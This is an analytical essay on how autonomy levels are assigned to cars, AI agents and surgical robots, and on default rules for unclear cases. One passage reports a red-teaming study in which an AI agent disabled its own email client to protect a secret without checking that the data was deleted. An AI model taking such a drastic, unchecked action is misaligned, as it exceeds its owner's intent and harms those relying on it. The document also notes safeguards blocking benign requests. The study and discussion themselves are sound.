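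On 16 April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met nearly 60 car industry representatives. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) reports, from a transcript that one participant confirmed, that carmakers may no longer use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" to advertise driver assistance. They also need approval before remotely updating such systems in cars already sold. A picture of the minutes that circulated widely on social media shows a longer list of banned terms, including "hands-free", "eyes-free" and "take over", the last because a takeover request belongs to Level 3.

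The ministry left the levels alone and restricted the words used to sell cars. The rule takes little judgment to apply, because an advertisement either contains a banned word or does not. It had some effect at once. Two days after the meeting, the supplier Horizon Robotics launched products that it described simply as "Level 2 driving-assist solutions", having dropped terms such as "smart driving". But sellers can easily get around the rule by using new words, and it does not help a tired driver react faster. In August 2026 China also issued a mandatory national standard on safety requirements for autonomous driving systems, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports.

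### Confusion in the middle levels

The fractions worked as advertising partly because few buyers know what the whole numbers mean. For *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how different groups use the SAE levels. They held a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference with seven experts from universities, research organisations, a vehicle authority and the car industry. The experts split into groups to represent drivers, manufacturers and policymakers. The researchers then looked at existing classifications, media reports, and the owners' manuals of Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, BMW and other makers.

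The workshop included no ordinary drivers, so its findings about drivers are experts' beliefs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and entirely European, and that they chose the documents as illustrations. The study is better evidence of the kinds of confusion that occur than of how common they are.

A 2019 study by Seppelt and colleagues found that only the extreme levels of driving automation, Levels 0 and 5, are clear to consumers. The study looked for better names and found none that worked best for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Another study found that, before the first car with a Level 3 system reached the European market, 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

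Hands-off Level 2 systems make the middle of the scale even less clear. Some can start a lane change themselves. Kim and colleagues point out that users may find such a system difficult to tell from Level 3. In both cases the car steers and the person's hands are free. Only the Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road, and this difference isn't apparent from the driver's seat unless the car enforces the duty. The name "Level 2+" adds to the problem by suggesting a car closer to Level 3.

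Most of this confusion comes from a lack of information rather than from vagueness. The manual can tell drivers whether they may look away. The manuals that Kim and colleagues examined do not mention the levels, but they do tell drivers to pay attention. Drivers would be just as confused if every boundary in J3016 were exact, because they still would not know where the boundaries were. An extra level would give them one more definition to learn.

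Specialists can misread the levels too. Kim and colleagues describe lane-keeping assistance as Level 1, although J3016 excludes it because it acts only momentarily. They seem to mean lane centring, since they write that the system keeps the car in the middle of the lane. The slip is small, but it concerns the distinction that the word "sustained" is meant to mark.

Kim and colleagues also found that people treat the levels as a ranking, even though the standard defines them as nominal categories. When carmakers and policymakers need to be precise, they tend to describe particular functions instead of using the levels. Some organisations use fewer categories when explaining automation to the public. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, for example, uses three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. The driver is responsible in the first, must resume driving on request in the second,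 and has nothing to do in the third. The three modes give less detail about the technology than the six levels, but each comes with a plain instruction for the driver.

### Tesla's supervised system

In October 2026, Tesla began calling its driver-assistance system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Critics had long called the older branding misleading, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). In 2025, California's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing. It backed down after Tesla phased out the name "Autopilot" and made clear that drivers have to supervise the system.

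The system's SAE level is the easiest part of the dispute to settle. It is Level 2 because drivers have to stay alert and ready to take control. Under J3016, the feature's design and the instructions to its user determine the role of each, regardless of a bold name or a good driving record. Calling the system "really" Level 2.9 because it drives so well would praise its performance without making it a borderline case.

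The dispute over the name "Full Self-Driving" is mainly about ambiguity and its use in marketing. SAE International avoids the term "self-driving" because people use it in at least three ways: when there is no driver, when nobody in the car is doing any of the driving, and when a system is doing any part of it. Tesla's system is self-driving only in the third sense, which also covers adaptive cruise control. "Full" adds to the confusion because SAE International reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5. When the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system in April 2026, it stated that a car equipped with the system "is not self-driving". Tesla's new name removes the misleading suggestion but does not change what the car can do.

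Whether Tesla may sell the system throughout the European Union is a separate legal question. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road, and that it does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171. The Netherlands therefore approved it provisionally under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, and the EU has to decide whether it is as safe as a compliant system. About a dozen countries have approved it nationally so far.

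The member states' technical committee may vote on 15 December 2026. It held two earlier meetings without a vote, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months. The system will be Level 2 whatever the committee decides.

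The countries also disagree about matters of fact. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to allowing hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's approval. Whether this is dangerous depends on how often the system makes mistakes there and how reliably drivers notice them in time. Tests and crash records can help answer that. France, which at first opposed the system, said in September that it would run its own tests.

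Some vagueness remains. The driver has to supervise, which allows a glance at the mirror but not a minute spent reading messages, and no exact length of time looking away from the road separates the two. It may also be unclear how close two safety records must be to count as equivalent, even when both are fully known.

Tesla and the authorities have dealt with some of these unclear cases by setting numbers. After pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla reduced how far drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car can now go 55 km/h instead of 75. The setting returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. The system also warns inattentive drivers earlier, and drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. The choice of 10 per cent over 9 or 11 is a practical one.

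An official Level 2+ for hands-off systems would not help the committee with its vote, because it would not show whether drivers keep watching the road or whether the system is as safe as one that follows the UN regulation. Its definition would also need a rule for Tesla's system, which allows hands-off driving at 129 km/h but not at 131.

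## How are AI agents that fit between two levels classified in practice?

SAE International classifies a driving feature by the level its maker intended. For AI agents, researchers have mostly assigned the levels themselves, using product documents, survey answers or weeks of watching agents at work. When an agent seems to fall between two levels, some researchers give it a range, while others add a label for the boundary or choose the lower level.

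### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without the user's involvement. Each level of autonomy gives the user a different role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans | Invoking the agent or approving its actions |
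| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs approval | Approving consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues imagine asking one agent, at each of five levels, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At Level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At Level 2, the two divide up the reading and analysis. At Level 3, the agent drafts a plan and revises it after hearing the user's comments. At Level 4, it shows the plan without asking for comments and stops only when it needs something like a password. At Level 5, it just delivers the report. The agent has the same model and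 tools throughout, so the levels don't measure its capabilities.

### Three versions on five levels

Version 0 of the approval series asks before every action, which matches Level 1. Feng and colleagues say that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user each time. But a Level 1 user also does the planning. If version 0 plans a bug fix itself and only needs a "yes" at each step, its user is an approver, as at Level 4. Level 4 users can also choose which actions need their approval, and a cautious user might choose all of them.

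Version 47 takes 94 of its 200 daily actions without asking and asks about the other 106. It is at Level 2 if the developer can take over the work at any point, Level 3 if the developer can only comment and request changes, and Level 4 if the developer can only approve or reject. The approval series doesn't specify which. Even if the developer can only approve or reject, Level 4 fits poorly, because its approvals are for consequential actions and version 47 asks about trivial and important actions equally often.

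Version 100 never asks for approval, which suggests Level 5. Level 4 may fit better if the developer can still send it a correction or has to give it a password when it gets stuck, because a Level 5 user can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

Most of this uncertainty comes from an incomplete description. Suppose the agent does all the planning and the developer can only approve or reject the actions it asks about. On the most natural reading, the developer is then an approver in versions 0 to 99 and an observer in version 100. This cut-off is as exact as the one between SAE Levels 3 and 4, but it too puts almost every version in one level.

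Elsewhere on the scale, an agent's possible actions range in small steps from renaming a variable to deleting a live database, with no obvious point at which they become consequential. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may find it hard to determine which actions are consequential, and they present this as a practical challenge for the agent. But someone who knew exactly what every action would do could still be unsure whether some of them count as consequential.

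The line between Levels 3 and 4 can also be unclear. A Level 3 agent might ask how the user wants the report formatted, while a Level 4 agent proposes bullet points and offers alternatives only if the user rejects them. An agent that starts by offering ten formats, or three, falls between the two.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and counts as Level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold T. If it falls short, a user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. The result depends on T, so an agent that succeeds alone 85 per cent of the time is Level 5 if T is 80 per cent but not if T is 90. The test also seems to measure how much help an agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much involvement its developer designed in. An agent that can finish every task alone may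 still ask permission at every step.

### How the AI Agent Index assigned levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels, which Feng also worked on, to 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. It placed chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT at Levels 1 to 3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, were at Levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents were at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing them, but often at Levels 3 to 5 once deployed, when an event such as a new email could start them with no human involved.

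Seven of the authors did the coding, each handling particular fields across all the products, which helps keep the levels consistent. They used public documents and demonstrations, created accounts where they could, and ran no experiments on the agents' behavior. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, they coded the most capable agent a customer could easily set up. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and GPT-5.2 searched the web for possible mistakes. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but they made substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products.

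Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7 per cent, which they resolved through discussion. This rate doesn't show how well coders agreed about autonomy levels, and the Index gives no separate agreement statistic for them. Only one of the 45 fields for each product records its autonomy level, so the 37 discrepancies could include none of the autonomy levels or all 30. The others include the product's name, website and price, which leave little room for dispute. The second annotators also reviewed existing entries, which makes agreement easier to reach than coding the products separately.

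### What the ranges mean

Four products show how different the reasons for a range can be.

| Product | Levels | Likely reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1–4 | The user can choose different modes |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | Tasks differ, and sensitive steps need approval |
| HubSpot Breeze | 1–3 in design, 5 when deployed | The user's role changes at deployment |
| Perplexity Comet | 4–5 | Unclear how far users can intervene |

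Claude Code's range of four levels is the easiest to explain because its autonomy depends on the setting. In plan mode it works much like a simple chatbot, and with automatic approval it can take several steps without asking. Each setting may have a clear level, so the range doesn't make the product a borderline case, just as offering both adaptive cruise control and automated parking doesn't make a car one.

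HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, requires approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that run in the background without it. The Index gives deployed agents Level 5 because it codes the most capable version, although a customer who keeps the default is still an approver. The Index also found no documented way to stop Breeze agents, so either the documentation is incomplete or Breeze lacks the off switch that Feng and colleagues require at Level 5.

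The Index states both that Perplexity's browser, Comet, has "no means for user involvement" during a task and that users "cannot easily intervene". The first statement describes Level 5, but the second implies that a determined user might still be able to step in. Testing the product would show what a user can do, but it might still be unclear how hard intervening has to be before users no longer count as having a means of involvement.

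Most of the ranges therefore seem to come from settings, types of task or missing information. Vagueness may also explain some, but the coding scheme would not show it, because coders had no standard entry for a product they understood fully and still couldn't assign to a single level. They had standard entries only for information they couldn't find and fields that didn't apply.

A catalogue can list an agent's autonomy level as a range, but a range causes problems when someone needs to count agents. The AI Agent Index website reports that only 4 of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself. To count the agents in that group, someone must decide whether each product belongs in it, and a range such as 1 to 4 doesn't settle that without a further rule.

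Level 5 can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, although the Index had already placed several products at Level 5. Both can be right, because one scale in the survey reserves its fifth level for systems that can perform *all* tasks without oversight, while Feng and colleagues ask only whether the user has a way to get involved. A simple agent that updates customer records on its own can reach Level 5 by the second test without coming close by the first.

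### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) gave in-between cases separate labels in *You Shall Not Pass!*, a survey of how much autonomy developers at Microsoft would accept from AI in their own work. They emailed 8,000 people and received 1,193 responses. They kept 448 after removing incomplete and careless responses, those from people with no AI experience, and 412 whose written answers had too little content.

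The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers divided these answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks and labeled each with the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate. They used five levels adapted from a 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris. At Level 1, AI has no part in the task. At Level 2, it makes suggestions, and at Level 3, it produces work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. At Level 4, it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at Level 5, it acts with minimal human involvement.

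About 8 per cent of the responses, or roughly 120, were ambiguous between two neighbouring levels and received a boundary label.

| Boundary label | What the response described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusing AI, except for suggestions in limited cases |
| 2–3 | AI producing something for the developer to extend |
| 3–4 | AI acting, with no mention of approval or a veto |
| 4–5 | AI acting while the developer only monitors it |

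Three language models from different companies classified every response separately, and a response received a label if at least two of them chose it. Each model applied a fixed series of tests, starting with refusals and ending with full automation, and stopped at the first match. A developer who demanded approval in one sentence and spoke of AI doing the work in another would therefore get Level 3.

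Two researchers then independently recoded the answers of 67 developers. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and with the models' majority at 0.95 and 0.92. One of the two had not helped develop the rules, which makes the figures more convincing.

We can learn very little from these figures about agreement on the boundary labels. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing Level 3 with Level 3–4 barely lowers it. If the sample was typical, it contained about 230 responses, of which about 18 had boundary labels. If the two researchers had differed by half a level on all 18 and agreed on everything else, the mean squared difference would be 0.08 × 0.5² = 0.02. Given how many responses were at Levels 4 and 5, chance alone would produce at least 1.1, so kappa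 would still be above 0.98. Choudhuri and colleagues give no separate figure for the boundary labels.

### What happened to the boundary labels

To calculate the overall percentages, the researchers counted each response labelled as between two levels at the lower level. This put 74 per cent of responses at or below Level 3, 10 per cent at Level 4 and 16 per cent at Level 5. They call this choice conservative, and it is cautious about how much autonomy developers accept. But it also favours their main finding, that most developers keep the final decision, because it counts every response between Levels 3 and 4 as one in which the developer keeps it.

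If all the boundary labels were 3–4 and the researchers had moved them up to Level 4 instead of down to Level 3, the share of responses above Level 3 would rise from 26 to about 34 per cent. The main finding would still hold, because about two thirds of the responses would be at or below Level 3 and the median would remain Level 3.

The main regression, used to find factors that predict the accepted level, treated a boundary label as an interval. For a 3–4 response, the model used the probability that the level was either 3 or 4. If it gave a developer a 40 per cent chance of accepting Level 3 and a 10 per cent chance of accepting Level 4, the response contributed a probability of 50 per cent. Recoding the response as Level 3 would reduce that to 40 per cent.

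The interval suits cases where the developer has a definite view but didn't state it fully. It is harder to justify for a strict borderline case, because it assumes one of the two levels is correct. An epistemicist would accept that assumption, but many other philosophers of vagueness would not.

Developers accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with, and more if they had experience with AI or were comfortable with risk. The type of task had larger effects. The odds of accepting a higher level were 58 per cent lower for design and planning than for writing code, 67 per cent lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication, and 67 per cent higher for testing, code review and security.

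Two other models showed the same overall pattern. One treated the levels as evenly spaced numbers, and the other only separated responses above Level 3 from the rest. Neither isolates the effect of the intervals, because the type of model also changed. But the findings seem unlikely to have depended on how the researchers treated 8 per cent of the responses.

Choudhuri and colleagues also modelled two boundaries separately. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI go from suggesting to producing work. Those who identified with a task were less likely to let AI decide without approval, while those who found the task demanding were more likely to. If each boundary has its own causes, that is a good reason to keep both in the scale, because developers would be giving up something different at each. However, the evidence that the causes differ is limited. Accountability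 was estimated to reduce the odds by 18 per cent at the first boundary and 9 per cent at the second, and the margins of error overlap widely.

### Did the boundary labels have clear edges?

Adding four boundary labels to a five-level scale creates nine categories and raises the number of cut-offs from four to eight. Some of the new cut-offs are precise on paper, because the researchers listed the phrases that counted as signs of approval, a veto and so on, and a response either contains one of them or doesn't.

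Applying the labels still took judgment. A response belongs at 2–3 if the developer would *extend* what the AI produces. The researchers placed one developer at Level 3 who wanted the AI to generate code that was easy to follow and to correct. The more a developer rewrites, the closer correcting comes to extending, and the rules do not specify how much rewriting moves a response from Level 3 to 2–3.

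A similar case occurs at the upper end of the scale, where another developer wrote that implementation "shouldn't require too much oversight" and received Level 5. The phrase suggests that some oversight would remain, which might fit 4–5 or even Level 4. But Level 5 allows "minimal" involvement, and "minimal" also has borderline cases.

The labels also cover different kinds of uncertainty. Someone who receives a 3–4 label has not mentioned approval or a veto but might well have a clear opinion about both, so a follow-up question could settle many of these cases. A developer who has explained exactly how they would extend the AI's draft is more likely to be a strict borderline case. The 8 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many responses were vague, and we can't compare it with the borderline shares calculated earlier for imaginary zones.

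The researchers had no label for a response that could be either Level 3 or Level 3–4, so the coders had to choose one. Hampton and colleagues found that people were no more consistent at the two edges of a middle option than at a single boundary. Nobody has tested whether that is also true of these labels.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the difficult boundary was between an agent that gets stuck and one that asks for help when it should. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and nearly unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. In one case, an agent disabled its email client to protect a secret, without checking that it had deleted the sensitive information.

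The team described the agents' autonomy with a scale from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). It runs from Level 0, a factory arm that repeats fixed movements, to Level 5, a system that runs a farm without human oversight. A Level 2 agent handles well-defined parts of a task, like a robot vacuum that cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles. A Level 3 agent can also decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

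Shapira and colleagues conclude that their agents "appear to operate" at Level 2. The agents sent emails and ran commands by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Getting stuck and waiting did not qualify them for Level 3, which requires an agent to monitor its own limits and start the handover.

Some of their own observations point towards Level 3. The agents answered routine emails alone but initiated a handover to their owners when messages were unusual or suspicious. They also tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to act independently.

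The classification depends on the word "reliably", which is not in Mirsky's definition of Level 3. No particular share of successful handovers marks the point at which an agent becomes reliable. Level 2 is a reasonable choice given how badly some of the agents failed, but even a complete record of their handovers would not by itself settle the level. Mirsky co-wrote *Agents of Chaos*, so unfamiliarity with the scale can't explain the difficulty of classifying the agents.

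Mirsky's example of Level 1 is a grammar checker that changes nothing unless the user approves. Mirsky notes that such tools now often correct mistakes without asking, but still calls them Level 1.

### One kind of surgery, several levels

Surgical robots have had autonomy levels for longer than AI agents, and specialists still assign similar machines to different levels. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) examined 49 robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It placed 42 at Level 1 (the surgeon controls every movement), 4 at Level 2 and 3 at Level 3. One of the Level 3 robots, the TSolution One, prepares bone for a hip or knee implant while the surgeon watches.

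*Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) calls the same kind of bone milling a Level 4 action. In dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns Level 2 to robots that drill the jaw according to a plan.

Much of the difference in how these machines are classified comes from what the writers emphasise, though the machines are not identical. Lee and colleagues focus on who makes the plan. At Level 2 the surgeon supplies the information for it, at Level 3 the robot proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise, and at Level 4 the robot selects one plan for the surgeon to approve. Gumbs and colleagues stress that the machine removes the bone and the surgeon only supervises. The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because it considers that none of the robots it has cleared has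 any autonomy. On that view, even the TSolution One would be at Level 1.

Agreeing on one question would remove most of this disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. A surgical robot might propose five plans, two plans, or a single plan that the surgeon can still revise. A robot that proposes a single plan is hard to distinguish from one that selects a plan and asks the surgeon to approve it.

The dental classification also splits Level 2. A robot at that level is semi-active if the surgeon moves its arm into the patient's mouth, and active if it moves the arm there itself. This is a promising way to add detail, because each half has its own description and an observer can usually see whether the surgeon or the robot moved the arm.

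### Do people agree more on a coarser scale?

No published study seems to have asked the same people to classify the same AI agents or surgical robots on both a coarse and a fine autonomy scale, then compared how well they agreed on each. A single researcher assessed the device records for the 49 surgical robots, and Lee and colleagues report no agreement figure. Gumbs and colleagues propose a separate six-level scale for how advanced an operating room is, and say that agreement between its raters still needs testing.

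Other fields have compared finer and coarser categories, with mixed results. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three professional dictionary-makers chose the meaning of a word in 363 sentences. With an average of 7.7 meanings to choose from, all three agreed only 35.5 per cent of the time. Merging similar meanings reduced the average to 4.2 and raised agreement considerably. Part of the rise was due to chance, since people who guess agree more often when they have fewer options. Corrected for chance, agreement still rose from 0.43 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

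Agreement on autonomy levels also needs to be corrected for chance. Two people who guess at random agree half the time on a two-level scale, a fifth of the time on a five-level scale and a ninth of the time on a nine-level scale. Raw agreement is therefore usually higher on a coarser scale, even if its boundaries are no clearer.

*CQA-Eval* (2025) compared experts who judged whole answers to medical questions with experts who judged them sentence by sentence. Judging by sentence raised chance-corrected agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A sentence can be right or wrong on its own, but its relevance may depend on the rest of the answer. Judging agents action by action could have similarly mixed effects, because logs usually show whether a person approved an action, but whether the action was consequential may depend on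 what the agent did next.

*Guidelines for Fine-grained Sentence-level Arabic Readability Annotation* (2024) is a closer comparison because it uses an ordered scale. Annotators rated how difficult sentences were to read, and the researchers then merged the levels into coarser scales. On the coarser scales, the annotators' ratings differed by fewer levels on average, but by a larger share of the scale. This resembles the trade-off Ofqual described for exam grades.

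The 30 products in the AI Agent Index would be a good sample for the missing test of whether a finer scale has clearer boundaries or only more of them. Researchers would first have to hold each product's settings constant and fill in the missing information, so that any remaining disagreement was about the levels. Two groups of coders could then classify the products separately, one using five levels and the other using two or three, and researchers could compare the groups' results at each boundary.

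## Does a rule for unclear cases settle them?

When Choudhuri and colleagues could not choose between two levels for a response, they counted it at the lower one. This is a default rule for treating unclear cases. An organisation worried about safety would probably prefer the opposite default and place an agent at the higher level whenever its level is unclear. It could then keep its existing scale. Assessors would not have to agree on whether version 47 is autonomous, as long as they agreed that the case was unclear.

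Courts use similar rules. For instance, they may apply a vague criminal law only in clear cases, so a defendant in an unclear case goes free. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how much such rules can settle.

### Sacrilegious contracts

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. People are deeply divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and very few of the legislators had considered the question. Many lawyers would conclude that "sacrilegious" is vague and that the law therefore does not settle whether the contract is valid.

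The law could deal with such cases by creating an intermediate category. Dworkin describes a legal system in which a contract is valid if both parties are over 21, invalid if either is under 16, and "inchoate" if the younger is in between. A judge may choose whether to enforce an inchoate contract. But real lawyers have no such category, and treat every contract that isn't valid as invalid. Dworkin thinks the concept is meant to divide contracts this way, because a judge must either enforce a contract or refuse to, and the concept tells the judge which to do. A company that has to permit or forbid an agent is in much the same position.

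Dworkin's alternative is a rule of interpretation under which, if the claim that a contract is sacrilegious "is not true, then the law must treat it as false". If Tom's contract is a borderline case, it would then be valid, because the statute would affect only contracts in "the indisputable core of the language employed". Dworkin doesn't find this rule attractive, but he uses the example to show that a vague word in a statute does not have to leave the law without an answer.

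Dworkin also considers an objection. Suppose we line up contracts from the clearly sacrilegious to the clearly innocent. For those around the middle, "This contract is sacrilegious" is neither true nor false, so the rule treats it as false. But about a third of the way along, it may be unclear whether the sentence is true or neither true nor false, and a judge would not know what to do with those contracts.

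Dworkin replies that this objection conflicts with the theory behind it, according to which a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false. If so, it is false that the sentence is true, and the rule applies. True, false and neither cover every case, with no room for doubt between them. In a footnote, Dworkin agrees that a judge may still be unsure whether a contract falls under the rule, but considers this a problem for those who say that vague sentences can be neither true nor false.

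### When is a case clear?

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, objected to the two sharp lines Dworkin had drawn. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, reports Raz's view that there are typically no lines between clear and unclear cases, because "vagueness is 'continuous'". Endicott agrees, but says this does not yet answer Dworkin's reply about the three possibilities.

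Endicott's own answer is that Dworkin's opponents should not have called borderline sentences "neither true nor false". As the sun goes down, it can be unclear whether a moment belongs to dusk or darkness, but this doesn't mean a third state comes between them. If we say only that it is *unclear* whether a contract is sacrilegious, Dworkin's rule becomes an instruction to treat a contract as innocent whenever a competent and informed speaker would hesitate to call it sacrilegious. Such speakers cannot say exactly where their hesitation begins, so the rule makes fewer cases uncertain but leaves some.

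Endicott argues in *Ronald Dworkin y las consecuencias de la vaguedad* that putting "clearly", "definitely" or "indisputably" in front of a vague adjective produces another vague phrase, so a rule that limits a law to clear cases cannot remove the vagueness. Philosophers study the same problem with the "definitely" operator. An official faces the remaining doubt no matter whose theory is to blame for it, so Endicott is right on the practical question. Dworkin is still right that one vague word in a statute does not show that the law as a whole gives no answer.

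In *Garner v Burr* (1951), English judges disagreed about whether a chicken coop on wheels was a vehicle, and about whether the answer was clear. Lawrence Burr had pulled the coop along a road on iron wheels, and the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, they put special weight on certainty in criminal law. The appeal court cared more about protecting road surfaces and told them to convict. Its judges seem to have thought that the coop was clearly a vehicle. A rule that favours the defendant in unclear cases could not have settled the matter, because the judges would first have had to agree that the case was unclear.

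### The default rule in the approval series

In the earlier model of the approval series, the cut-off for "autonomous" is 50 and the margin for error is 5, so versions 45 to 54 are borderline. Under the default rule, the organisation treats these versions as autonomous and only versions 0 to 44, which are clearly not autonomous, as supervised.

But assessors cannot tell exactly where the clear cases end. In this model, it is unclear whether versions 40 to 49 are *clearly* not autonomous. The default rule therefore settles versions 50 to 54, which now plainly get the stricter treatment. Versions 45 to 49, including version 47, are still in dispute, and versions 40 to 44 are now in dispute too. The rule moves the disputed range down by five versions but leaves it ten versions long.

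The organisation could add a second default that also treats a version as autonomous if it is unclear whether that version is an unclear case. The disputed versions would then be 35 to 44. Each further default moves them down another five places, and after the tenth, the organisation cannot treat even version 0 as supervised.

Treating borderline versions as autonomous is still a useful default if wrongly treating a version as supervised is much worse than the opposite error. Suppose that, for all the assessors know, the cut-off is equally likely to be any whole number from 45 to 55. Treating a supervised version as autonomous causes a loss of 1 unit in needless safeguards, while treating an autonomous version as supervised causes a loss of 20 units. Version 45, the lowest in the borderline zone, is autonomous only if the cut-off is exactly 45, which has a probability of 1/11. Even so, treating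 it as supervised has an expected loss of 20/11, or about 1.8 units, compared with 10/11, or about 0.9, for treating it as autonomous.

More generally, if a missing safeguard is r times as bad as a needless one, caution has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the version is autonomous exceeds 1/(1 + r). If r = 20, that threshold is just under 5 per cent. The table shows the total expected loss across the series for different points at which an assessor might start treating versions as autonomous.

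| First version treated as autonomous | Cost if missing safeguards are 20 times worse | Cost if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 45 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 2.7 |
| 55 | 100.0 | 5.0 |

For example, an assessor who starts at 50 risks missing safeguards on versions 45 to 49. Their probabilities of being autonomous run from 1/11 to 5/11 and add up to 15/11. The probabilities of needless safeguards on versions 50 to 54 also add up to 15/11. The total is 20 × 15/11 + 15/11, or 28.6.

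Without the default rule, a reasonable assessor could start anywhere from 45 to 55. With it, the range is 40 to 50. If missing safeguards are 20 times worse than the opposite error, the rule reduces the highest loss in the range from 100 units to 28.6. Assessors can still disagree, but over versions where mistakes do less harm. If both errors are equally bad, however, the highest loss doubles from 5 units to 10.

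These figures are based on the assumption that there is a correct cut-off that nobody knows. Someone who thinks borderline versions have no correct level can instead read each probability as the share of competent assessors who would call that version autonomous.

Needless safeguards make a model less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes programs that screen requests to Fable 5.1 for help with cyberattacks. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that these programs would block some "benign or borderline uses". A security engineer with a legitimate question may get no answer.

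### Safeguards for a model that might not need them

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a default rule for unclear cases. The policy linked dangerous-capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards rather than levels of autonomy. Anthropic had to apply the next level if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

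Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. The company worried that the model might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know the model was dangerous, but thought it was too close to the threshold to rule that out.

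The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, along with programs that blocked a narrow class of weapons-related requests. Anthropic could relax them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun work on ASL-3 in advance because it expected upcoming models to come closer to the threshold, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it.

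OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It classified ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with GPT-5 a month later.

The doubt in such cases comes from both measurement and the wording of the threshold. Suppose that in a trial with a harmless stand-in task, a model raises novices' success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Four times as many participants would cut that margin to about 5 points, but no number of participants can show whether a rise of 20 points counts as "meaningful" help. To decide that, someone has to choose a number or make a judgment.

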